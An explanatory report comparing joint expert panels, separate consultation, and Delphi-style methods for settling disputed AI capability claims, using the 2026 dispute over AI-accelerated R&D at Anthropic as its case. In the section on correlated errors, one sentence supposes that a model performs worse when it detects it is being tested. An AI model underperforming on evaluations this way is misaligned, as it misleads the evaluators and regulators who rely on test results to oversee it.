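# Joint Expert Panels and Separate Expert Consultation on Disputed AI Capabilities and Risks

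## Joint panels, separate consultation and disputed claims about AI

Governments, companies and courts often need to answer factual questions on which the evidence is incomplete and specialists disagree. They can convene a panel of experts to examine the evidence together and issue one answer, or consult experts separately and combine the replies themselves. Many procedures mix the two. Researchers have compared these arrangements for decades in other fields, and the comparison now matters for artificial intelligence, where people dispute what the newest systems can do and how dangerous they are.

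One such dispute, in the autumn of 2026, was over whether AI had doubled the pace of AI development at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this. A doubling means that the company makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its baseline pace, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the company's answer changed: in August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and on 10 November it stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, on the strength of what it expected from future models. In between, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated from 11 weeks of work with internal data that the pace had about doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez, in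 *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

A regulator that wanted its own answer could convene a joint panel of, say, eight specialists. They would receive the same test scores, staffing figures and interview notes, question the company's researchers, argue about what the scores mean, and publish one text with an estimate, a range and any dissent. The regulator could instead consult eight experts separately. Each would study the question alone and send back an estimate of the speed-up and a probability that it had reached a factor of two, without seeing the others' replies. The regulator would then have to combine the eight replies into one. In a mixed design, the experts would first answer alone, then read or hear one another's estimates and reasons and answer again, still alone. The regulator would combine the second set of answers.

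### Arrangements and ways of combining judgments

A joint panel is a group of experts who see the same evidence, discuss it and issue one finding, with or without recorded dissent. A finding is a stated answer to a factual question, together with its uncertainty and its grounds. In separate consultation, experts are asked individually, without discussing the question with each other, and whoever asked them combines their answers. In a mixed design, experts judge alone, exchange reasons and judge alone again. All three are forms of expert elicitation, a formal process for obtaining people's judgments.

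Behavioural aggregation combines judgments by having the experts talk until they agree or vote. Mathematical aggregation applies a formula to judgments that the experts gave separately. If three experts put the chance of a doubling at 20, 40 and 90 per cent, the plain mean is 50 per cent; if the organiser gives the third expert double weight, it is 60. If the same three talked, they might settle near 90 because the third expert had seen data the others had not, or near 30 because that expert had misread a chart. They might also settle near 90 because the third expert was the most senior person in the room. A formula reflects none of these reasons, good or bad, unless the organiser builds them into the weights.

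Experts can study the evidence jointly and still judge it separately. For example, a panel might spend a week reading evidence and questioning witnesses together. Each member then writes down a probability in private, and a secretary averages the figures. The reverse also occurs, when specialists study different parts of a file alone and then meet to vote on the whole.

METR's work at Anthropic combined the two methods. A team examined the data and wrote one report, but some of its material came from asking people individually. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR drew on interviews and informal polls in which staff who used the company's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is far more than a doubling, partly because of what the staff were estimating.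 As Zinner points out, Anthropic's policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

Individual answers can also share a fault. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and referred to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Colleagues who share training, data or assumptions may all overrate how much AI helps them, and averaging more of their answers does not remove this correlated error.

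### Why the evidence on AI is so often in dispute

Test results depend on how hard testers try to get a model's best performance. Evaluators call this work capability elicitation, which is unrelated to expert elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, train the model further on similar tasks, or give it software tools and repeated attempts. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute described how far elicitation can reveal a model's full capabilities as an open scientific question. It admitted that its own efforts were far from the ceiling a well-motivated user could reach. It also warned that a model can look too capable if testers tune it on the same tasks they later score.

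Short testing periods make it harder for experts to agree on what a model's failure means. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio reported its working conditions against a voluntary standard that lists 20 business days as often necessary. If a model fails a task on the fourth day of testing, one expert may conclude that it lacks the capability, and another that nobody has yet found the right way to prompt it.

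Tests also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. When an older model scores 95 per cent and a newer one 98, the newer model may be slightly better or far better. In *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wunan passed on a comment that Anthropic had described its models as close to the maximum score on all of its tests of AI research ability. The account is second-hand, but it shows the usual consequence. Because the tests were of little further use, the argument moved to staff members' own estimates of how much AI helped them, which wunan did not believe.

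METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. His reasons may well be sound, but panel members without access to the evidence still have to take the word of those who have it. The same problem can arise without redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that the February report contained no redactions on which Anthropic asked METR to comment, but relied substantially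 on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey.

Vague thresholds add disputes that further testing would not settle. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether AI accounts for a "substantial" part of the doubling, and it covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". In a system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold. A day later, it declared in a filing that the threshold had been met. Zinner observes that both can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the expected course of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared her colleagues' report with the policy and thought it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible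 that Anthropic had crossed it as early as mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against that view.

Finally, few people with the expertise needed have no ties to a developer. NPR reports an estimate that the field of evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed those of the people they assess. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, meaning that Accenture's staff work inside Anthropic with access to internal systems or people, but Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to companies as part of their business relationship. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed free access to their products, an office in a research centre that also hosts some of their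 staff, and close personal relationships between some of its people and theirs. A convener who excluded everyone with such ties would lose much of the relevant knowledge.

### Fact, definition and acceptable risk

Experts who seem to disagree about an AI system may instead disagree about what its test results are evidence of. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish criteria that can be measured directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from constructs that cannot, such as intelligence. One of their examples is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some developers have taken it as evidence of graduate-level reasoning in general, but supporting that claim would require a test that covers more kinds of reasoning and more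 subjects. Two experts can therefore accept the same score but disagree about whether it shows "reasoning", and rerunning the test would not resolve their disagreement.

The doubling question involves disputes about facts, definitions and acceptable risk. How fast Anthropic's test scores have risen is a question of fact. So is how much of the rise AI caused, but that is harder to answer because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's caveats, including that the acceleration may hold only for well-specified tasks, which a program or a model can grade, and not for messier work. Whether messier work has sped up is also a question of fact. Whether a speed-up in gradable tasks alone should count as "progress" is a question about what the threshold means. Whether a company may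 keep developing at twice its former pace, with given safeguards, is a question about how much risk people should bear and who decides.

Expert judgment can settle disputes of fact when the evidence is good enough, and can otherwise give a range that reflects the uncertainty. When the dispute is over a definition, experts can show which readings are workable and what follows from each, but someone with authority over the rule has to choose. AISI aimed to do this by defining in advance which test results would count as above a threshold. Once the people responsible have chosen a definition, testers can resolve what had been a dispute over wording. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is even further outside the experts' competence. They can estimate the chance and size of a harm, but a virologist or machine-learning researcher has no special standing to say how much of it the public should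 accept. Eight panelists could agree on every estimate and still split five to three on whether a model is "too dangerous" because they differ on how much risk is acceptable.

### Five measures of a reliable finding

Accuracy is how close a finding is to the truth. For a quantity, such as the factor by which progress has sped up, it is the distance between the estimate and the true value. For a probability, a common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. An expert who gave a true claim a probability of 90 per cent scores 0.01, and one who gave it 20 per cent scores 0.64, so lower is better. In AI, the truth is often learned late or never. Organisers can partly get round this by scoring experts on seed questions, whose answers they already know or soon will. Those scores support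 a finding on the disputed question only to the extent that both kinds of question require the same skill.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true. If a panel is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 statements to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent will be true, and about nine in ten of the ranges it gives with 90 per cent confidence will contain the true value. A single finding, such as one range for Anthropic's speed-up, cannot show whether a panel is well calibrated, because it will be right or wrong only once. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing little. For example, a forecaster who knows only that one in five new models passes a certain test, and so gives every model a 20 per cent chance, may be perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which models are more likely to pass.

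A finding is reproducible if a second group, given the same question and evidence, would reach it too. This can be checked without knowing the truth, which makes it valuable for disputed claims. The August figures on Anthropic's pace are a small example. The company reported acceleration by less than a factor of two, and Zinner recounts that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version of the company's report. The numbers agree, but METR still thought the public version understated the acceleration, so two groups can reproduce a result and differ over what a reader should take from it. Agreement is also weaker evidence when both groups share the assumptions that might be wrong.

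A finding should report the spread of views and the reasons for it, including whether dissenters dispute a fact or a definition. The three experts' estimates of 20, 40 and 90 per cent have a mean of 50, which none of them believes. A reader who sees only the mean would think all three were unsure, when one was nearly certain. A panel's agreed text can mislead in the same way if members drop their objections to agree on wording.

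Independence from interested parties concerns who can influence the answer and what they stand to gain. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR examined its data, and NDTV describes the offering as potentially the largest ever. Besides paying an evaluator, a developer can influence findings by choosing who does the evaluation, setting the number of testing days, deciding which documents outsiders see and removing passages from what they publish. A rival company, or an organisation whose funding depends on public alarm, can have the opposite interest. An outsider with no access may be independent and still be wrong. Independence matters most where the other four measures are hardest to apply, because a reader who cannot check the evidence has to rely on the people who could.

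## What theory predicts about pooling and discussion

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority vote should be more reliable than one person's judgment. His jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters rises, and its chance of error shrinks towards zero. Most later work on the theorem concerns what happens when these conditions fail.

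### The jury theorem

Suppose five evaluators, working independently, must each say whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The chance that exactly three are right is 0.309 (ten possible combinations, each with probability 0.7³ × 0.3²). The chance of exactly four is 0.360, and of all five 0.168, so the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With three evaluators the figure is 78 per cent, with nine 90 per cent, and with 25 about 98 per cent. The majority does better than any one evaluator, even though they share no information, because their errors are independent and the others usually outvote anyone who errs.

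The effect reverses when each evaluator is right less than half the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 32 per cent of the time, and adding more evaluators lowers that figure further.

A high overall success rate can also hide failure on the cases that matter most. If one model in ten is dangerous in some respect, an evaluator who calls every model safe is right 90 per cent of the time. Five such evaluators would always agree and have the same success rate, but they would miss every dangerous model. One later version of the theorem therefore requires voters to be right more often than not whichever answer is true.

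The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a similar difficulty with very specific claims. A climate panel may easily recognise that temperatures will rise, but it would struggle to recognise that they will rise by 2.3 degrees, even if that is true, because the evidence also fits many nearby figures. A panel voting on whether research at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of exactly 1.97 would have the same trouble, and would do better to give an estimate with a range.

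Adding members to a group can make its majority less accurate if the members differ in ability. If one evaluator is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of the three is right about 79 per cent of the time. The convener would do better to ask the first evaluator alone, but only a convener who knows which evaluator that is can do so. On disputed questions about AI, the convener often has only job titles and reputations to go by, unless the experts have answered seed questions.

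### Shared evidence and correlated errors

Experts consulted separately can still make correlated errors, because they may have read the same reports and trained in the same methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such shared influences common causes of votes. If one expert is wrong, the shared material is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose the five evaluators all work from one test report. The report is sound four times in five, and each evaluator then has a five in six chance of being right. It is misleading one time in five, perhaps because the test questions had leaked into the model's training data, and each evaluator then has only a one in six chance of being right. Each is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the majority of five is now right only 78 per cent of the time instead of 84. Adding evaluators brings that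 figure closer to 80 per cent but never above it, because even a very large group would almost always be wrong when the report was misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem of this kind, which they summarise as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

It therefore matters whether an extra expert brings new evidence or another reading of the existing evidence. Evaluators who each design and run their own tests come closer to Condorcet's conditions than evaluators who comment on the developer's results. But separate tests can share a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of doctors who run independent virus tests on one patient, whose physiology may make all the tests unreliable. Similarly, if a model performs worse when it detects that it is being tested, every evaluator's tests may understate what it can do.

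For numerical estimates, there is a simple formula for the cost of shared error. Let n experts each give an estimate, and let the error in each have variance s², a measure of its typical size. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors is ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

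variance of the mean = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With r = 0 the variance is s²/n, so ten experts cut it to a tenth of s². With r = 0.5, ten experts cut it only to 0.55s², which makes them worth about 1.8 independent experts (1/0.55). In general, n experts are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/r however large n becomes. Clemen and Winkler (1985) described these limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found the loss of precision remarkably large.

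| Correlation of errors | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Experts' judgments correlate strongly in practice. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated* cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. The average correlation between two forecasters was 0.60. Other studies it cites found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Putting 0.60 into the formula would make the 13 forecasters worth about 1.6 independent ones, but this probably overstates the loss, because 0.60 is a correlation between forecasts, while r is a correlation between errors. Good forecasters'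 forecasts correlate partly because they all follow the true values.

Broomell and Budescu also modelled why experts agree. Each expert in their model takes a weighted average of the available cues, such as test results, and makes some random error. Experts' judgments correlate more when they weight the cues similarly and when there are more cues, but the correlation between the cues themselves is central. If AI models that do well on one coding test usually do well on the others, two evaluators who rely on different coding tests will still tend to agree. Random error lowers the correlation between experts, so low correlation may only mean that a group's members are careless and is not by itself a reason to trust them.

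An independent expert can be worth adding even if less accurate than the others. Suppose a convener has one expert with error variance 1. Adding an equally accurate expert whose errors correlate at 0.8 with the first expert's reduces the error variance of their mean estimate to 0.9. Adding instead an outsider with error variance 1.5, whose errors are uncorrelated with the first expert's, reduces it to 0.625. For questions about AI, the outsider might be a statistician or a specialist in another field who has never worked with the developers. If the outsider knows so little that their error variance exceeds 2.6, the second expert would be the better addition.

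The formula also assumes that the experts' errors average out to zero over many questions. If every expert overestimates by 30 per cent, their mean will also be 30 per cent too high, however many experts there are.

### What discussion can add and destroy

Discussion lets a group use evidence that only some of its members hold. Suppose three evaluators each begin with even odds that a model has crossed a threshold. Each then runs a different experiment and gets a result that is three times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it has not. Each evaluator's odds are now 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. An organiser who averages the three reports gets 75 per cent. But if the results are independent, together they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3, to 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent. The evaluators would see this once they shared their results.

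If all three had instead read the same experiment, 75 per cent would have been the right answer. The three numbers are the same in both cases, so an organiser who receives only numbers cannot tell the cases apart. This is a strong argument for making experts exchange reasons, in a meeting or in writing. Doing so may also reveal that somebody misread a chart or ran a model with the wrong settings.

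The drawback of discussion is that it makes members' judgments more alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, deliberation widens the range of sources behind each member's judgment but also makes the members' sources more similar. Suppose discussion led the five evaluators to the same opinion every time. The panel would then be right exactly as often as any one member. Five evaluators who never met were right 84 per cent of the time, so discussion would have to raise each member's accuracy from 70 per cent to more than 84 to be worthwhile. That is a large improvement, though not an absurd one if members hold very different evidence. If they all read the same file beforehand, they have less to learn from each other.

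The Stanford Encyclopedia conjectures that deliberation usually makes individuals more accurate, but notes that it sometimes spreads misleading evidence or gives a bad leader influence. A group may also be too large for useful discussion, and members of large groups may feel less responsible for the answer and put less effort into it. Theory alone cannot determine whether discussion helps on balance, because that depends on how much each member knows that the others do not and on how they talk to each other.

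Discussion can go wrong even if nobody is vain, timid or irrational. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who make a choice one after another, where each person has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose. An informational cascade begins when it becomes sensible for someone to follow the people before them regardless of their own evidence.

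In a hypothetical panel, eight specialists say in turn whether a model is dangerous. Each has already judged the evidence privately, with a 70 per cent chance of being right.

1. The first specialist has nothing else to go on and reports her own reading, say "dangerous".
2. The second can infer her reading from her answer. If his own agrees, he also says "dangerous". If it points the other way, the evidence is evenly balanced and he may as well toss a coin.
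3. If the first two have both said "dangerous", the third should say the same even if her own reading is "safe". The two answers before her outweigh it.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have said "dangerous" in any case, so her answer adds nothing. He is in exactly the position that she was in, and so is everyone after him.

The panel then reports eight votes to none, on the evidence of at most two people. By the formula in the 1992 paper, when private readings are right 70 per cent of the time, a long line of speakers settles on the wrong answer about 25 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 30 per cent for one specialist alone. That formula assumes that people who are torn toss a coin. If they follow their own reading instead, as in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), the figure falls to about 16 per cent. Under either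 rule, a longer line of speakers barely helps. Nine specialists voting by secret ballot would be wrong about 10 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, and that figure would keep falling as more voted.

Cascades also start early. In the 2021 review's calculations, fewer than four people, on average, act on their own evidence before a cascade begins, even when that evidence is very weak. In a real meeting, respect for senior colleagues and concern for reputation may add to the effect.

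Panels are usually better off than this model suggests, because their members can explain themselves. The 1992 paper concentrated on the least informative case, in which people see only what others chose. If speakers also share their evidence, the group can pool it, and a run of contrary results can change the group's mind. A panel can therefore protect itself by asking for test results and reasons before verdicts. It can also ask for answers on a scale. An answer of "55 per cent" reveals much more than a "yes", and Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work showing that groups generally converge on the right choice when the possible choices are continuous. Neither remedy is complete, since experts cannot always explain why a result seems odd to them.

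The order of speaking matters too. If the best-informed person speaks first, the second defers, and nobody else's evidence is used. This can happen even if the first speaker is only slightly better informed than the others. A better-informed person who speaks late may break a mistaken cascade, because they have more reason to trust their own evidence. The 1992 paper therefore suggests that it may be best for the least accurate people to decide first and the most accurate last, though this order would not easily arise by itself. The chair of a panel can impose it, but only by knowing who is best informed. Collecting everyone's first answer before revealing any of them is simpler, and a mixed design begins this way.

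One modest new result can be enough to reverse a cascade, because a unanimous group may be relying on two people's evidence. If a panel that was unanimous in June changes its mind in July after a single extra test, the July result need not have been dramatic, since the June agreement may have rested on very little evidence.

### Rules for combining probabilities

An organiser who consults experts separately, or collects private answers after a discussion, still has to combine the answers. Suppose three evaluators give probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 that a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help. Two of the rules below use odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The evaluators' odds are 0.25, 1 and 9. The natural logarithms of these, called log-odds, are −1.39, 0 and 2.20. On this scale, even odds are zero,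 and equally strong evidence for and against a claim has equal and opposite values.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Take the middle value | 0.50 |
| Linear mean | Add the probabilities and divide by three | 0.53 |
| Logarithmic pool | Average the log-odds (0.27) and convert back to a probability | 0.57 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremised by 1.5 | Multiply the average log-odds by 1.5 (0.41) and convert back | 0.60 |

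The median suits a group in which some answers may be careless or dishonest. If the third evaluator raised their estimate from 0.9 to 0.999, the median would not change. But this also means that the third evaluator's extra confidence has no effect even if it is well founded. With only three experts, the median is just one person's answer.

The linear mean makes sense when the organiser believes that one of the experts is relying on the right assumptions but cannot tell which. If each expert is equally likely to be that one, the probability of the claim is the mean of their answers. The mean's Brier score can also never be worse than the average of the experts' own scores. If the model turns out to be capable of the attack, the three evaluators score 0.64, 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.30, while the mean scores a better 0.22. However, the mean does not add up the experts' separate evidence.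 In the earlier example of three independent experiments, it stayed at 75 per cent when the evidence supported 96 per cent.

Averaging also gives different answers depending on whether it is done before or after the evaluators update on new evidence. Suppose a public test then produces a result four times as likely if the model is capable as if it is not. If the evaluators update first, their probabilities become 0.50, 0.80 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.76. If the organiser averages the original probabilities and then updates that average, the answer is 0.82. With the logarithmic pool, the order makes no difference, and the answer is 0.84 either way. This makes the logarithmic pool attractive when experts treat their disagreements as differences in the strength of evidence, and when new public evidence keeps arriving.

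The weakness of the logarithmic pool is that one extreme answer can outweigh the others. If the first evaluator said 0.001 instead of 0.2, the linear mean would fall to 0.47, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.17. An answer of exactly zero would make the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the other two evaluators said. Organisers who use it have to stop experts from giving extreme numbers casually.

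Extremising pushes a combined probability away from the middle, on the reasoning that each expert has seen only part of the evidence and is therefore more cautious than the whole group should be. The right factor depends on how much their evidence overlaps. If all three evaluators have seen the same evidence, the factor should be 1, which leaves the pool at 0.57. If they started from even odds and their evidence is independent, it should be 3, which gives 0.69. Between these cases, the factor is the equivalent number of experts described earlier, if the evidence follows a normal distribution and each pair of experts overlaps equally. Three experts whose evidence correlates at 0.5 have an equivalent number of 1.5, so the factor in the table would be right for them.

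An organiser rarely knows the correlation, and extremising too much turns an underconfident forecast into an overconfident one. Seed questions can help to set the factor if they resemble the disputed question. The result also depends on the starting point. Suppose that only 5 per cent of models have some dangerous ability, and that three experts who know this give a combined probability of 0.30 that a particular model has it. Extremising away from one half by a factor of 1.5 lowers the estimate to 0.22, which is the wrong direction because the experts' evidence raised the probability above the base rate. Extremising away from the 5 per cent base rate by the same factor raises it to 0.55.

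The four rules in the table differ by 10 percentage points, while the experts differ by 70. Finding out why one expert says 0.9 would therefore probably be more useful than perfecting the rule. The choice of rule matters proportionally more for small probabilities, which are common in estimates of catastrophic risk. For answers of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2, the median is 1 per cent, the logarithmic pool 1.3 per cent and the linear mean 7 per cent. A regulator could defend any of these figures, so it should choose the rule before seeing the answers.

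### Votes on connected questions

Many thresholds have several parts, and majority votes on the parts can contradict the majority vote on the whole. For example, a company crosses a simplified version of Anthropic's threshold if the pace of its progress has doubled and AI is the main cause of any speed-up. Three evaluators vote as follows.

| | Has progress doubled? | Is AI the main cause? | Has the company crossed the threshold? |
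|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator B | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each evaluator's answers are consistent, a majority can accept two conditions and reject the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. On a panel of three judges, one majority may find that a contract was valid and a different majority that the defendant breached it, while only one judge finds the defendant liable. With three conditions and three voters, a majority can accept each condition even though all three voters reject the conclusion.

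A panel in this position will find that the company has crossed the threshold if it votes on the conditions and lets the conclusion follow, but that it has not if it votes only on the conclusion, even though the members' judgements are the same in both cases. Separate consultation has the same problem, because an organiser who takes the majority answer to each question in a questionnaire will find the same contradiction.

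The two procedures also make different mistakes. Suppose that the company has crossed the threshold, and that each of the three evaluators is right about each condition 70 per cent of the time, independently. Voting on the conditions detects the crossing about 61 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 49 per cent. An individual evaluator reaches the right conclusion only by being right about both conditions, which happens 49 per cent of the time. Because this is below one half, adding evaluators slowly makes a vote on the conclusion less accurate. With 25 evaluators, it would detect the crossing about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for votes on the conditions.

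Voting on the conclusion is better at avoiding false alarms. If progress has doubled but AI is not the main cause, three evaluators correctly find that the company has not crossed the threshold 89 per cent of the time when they vote on the conclusion, and 83 per cent of the time when they vote on the conditions. A regulator more worried about missed dangers than false alarms therefore has a reason to have evaluators vote on the conditions. Voting on the conclusion becomes more attractive if the experts judge the overall question better than its parts. For example, an engineer may be good at recognising when a research group is moving unusually fast but poor at judging how much of that speed is due to AI and how much to new staff.

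List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond simple majorities. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of individual judgments, treat all members alike and apply the same rule to every proposition. To guarantee collective judgments that are complete and consistent and that include everything that follows from them, a panel must give up at least one of these three properties.

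The panel can treat the propositions differently, for example by voting on the conditions and deriving the conclusion from them. It can stop treating members alike and let a chair settle any contradiction. It can also require a larger majority. With three propositions, the results cannot contradict each other if the panel adopts only those supported by more than two thirds of its members. In the example, a proposition would need all three votes, so the panel would make no finding on any of the questions. In a panel of nine, a proposition would need seven votes.

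Discussion could also prevent inconsistent majority votes, even without producing full agreement. Majority votes are consistent when the members can be ordered, for example from most to least sceptical about AI's contribution, so that on every question those who answer yes are on one side and those who answer no are on the other. The majority view is then the view of the person in the middle. It is uncertain whether discussion produces such an ordering, and List and Pettit suggest it only with a caution.

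For a panel on AI, it is usually most practical to divide the threshold into separate factual questions and decide before anyone votes whether the answers will determine the conclusion. If the panel decides afterwards, members will know which procedure favours their side. The panel should still publish each member's answer to every question, including whether the threshold was crossed. In the example, readers would then learn that two of the three evaluators did not think the company had crossed it, and that the two disagreed about why.

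Asking the evaluators for probabilities in private avoids part of the problem. If the three evaluators were certain of their answers, the arithmetic means would be 67 per cent for each condition and 33 per cent for the conclusion, which are consistent with one another. But if the regulator then treats everything above 50 per cent as established, it will again accept both conditions and reject the conclusion.

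## Experiments comparing groups that talk with individuals who are polled

Theory does not settle whether discussion improves a group's answer. For more than fifty years, researchers have tested this by giving groups questions with checkable answers and varying how the members communicate. Many of these experiments compare free discussion, the usual format for a joint panel, with mixed designs that restrict discussion. The benchmark is often the simple average of answers that people gave separately.

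### Four procedures

In free discussion, members sit together, talk in any order and settle on one answer. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) lists the usual complaints about this format: groups hurry towards a decision, pursue a narrow line of thought and give dominant people too much influence, while junior or less confident members keep their doubts to themselves.

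In the nominal group technique, which researchers also call estimate-talk-estimate, each member first writes down an estimate alone. The group then discusses the question freely, and the members separate to write down final estimates, which the organiser averages. Members never have to agree, and a member who was persuaded in the meeting by someone's rank can still reconsider in private.

In Delphi, the experts do not meet at all. The method dates from the late 1940s, according to RAND, the American research organisation where it originated. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical version as follows.

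1. A facilitator asks the panelists which issues matter and turns their replies into a questionnaire.
2. The panelists answer the questionnaire with numbers, in private.
3. The facilitator sends everyone the median answer and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, without names.
4. The panelists answer again. The facilitator may ask anyone outside the middle range for reasons, and passes these on anonymously.
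5. The rounds continue until the answers stop moving much, and the facilitator takes the mean or median of the last round.

Most experimenters skip the first step, stop after two or three rounds and leave out the reasons.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines features of both techniques. Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives a best estimate, along with the lowest and highest plausible values. A facilitator then shows the experts one another's estimates without names and leads a discussion, in person or by email. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) stress that the discussion should clear up ambiguous wording and test the evidence, and that the facilitator should not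 push for consensus. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adopt the protocol for estimating AI risk.

### Delphi against meetings and simple averages

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, counted five studies in which Delphi groups did better than freely interacting groups, one in which they did worse, and two ties. Compared with the averaged answers of people who had not interacted, Delphi groups did better in twelve studies and worse in two, again with two ties.

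The second score counts narrow and clear wins equally, so it can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Rowe and Wright later listed the twelve studies, and only five had reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds. Two of those may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by an amount that could have been due to chance. The remaining two found that it helped only under certain conditions. In one, accuracy rose for questions about when an event would happen but not about whether it would.

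The other was an experiment from 1971 with panels of computing staff and naval personnel. Over the rounds, a panel's answers became more accurate when the questions came from its own field and less accurate when they did not. People who know little about a question can only move towards the average of one another's guesses, so this result is a reason to be careful with experiments that ask students about things they know little about, such as the diameter of Jupiter.

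The comparison between Delphi and free discussion rests on even less evidence. Graefe and Armstrong removed two studies that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions. Of the remaining six, Delphi was more accurate in three, less accurate in one and tied in two. It is also unclear whether Delphi is better than the nominal group technique. Rowe and Wright found two studies in which nominal groups were more accurate, one in which Delphi was, and three with no notable difference. They argue for Delphi over nominal groups mainly because it is cheaper, since nobody has to travel.

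Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own comparison, randomly assigning 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, most of four to six people. They gave each group ten factual questions with percentage answers. For one question, they told the groups that 4.1 per cent of Americans were 65 or older in 1900 and asked for the percentage in 2000. They assigned eleven groups to each of four methods: free discussion, the nominal group technique, two rounds of Delphi with comments, and a prediction market, in which members traded contracts whose final value depended on the right answer.

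| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Improvement on the plain average of members' first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 0.54 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 0.41 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0.17 (six groups only) |
| Free discussion | 7.21 | no first answers collected |

The mixed designs ranked higher, but the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly better than free discussion on two of the ten questions and never significantly worse. Nominal groups were better on one and worse on another. The markets were worse on three and better on none, perhaps because traders could see that a price had moved but not why.

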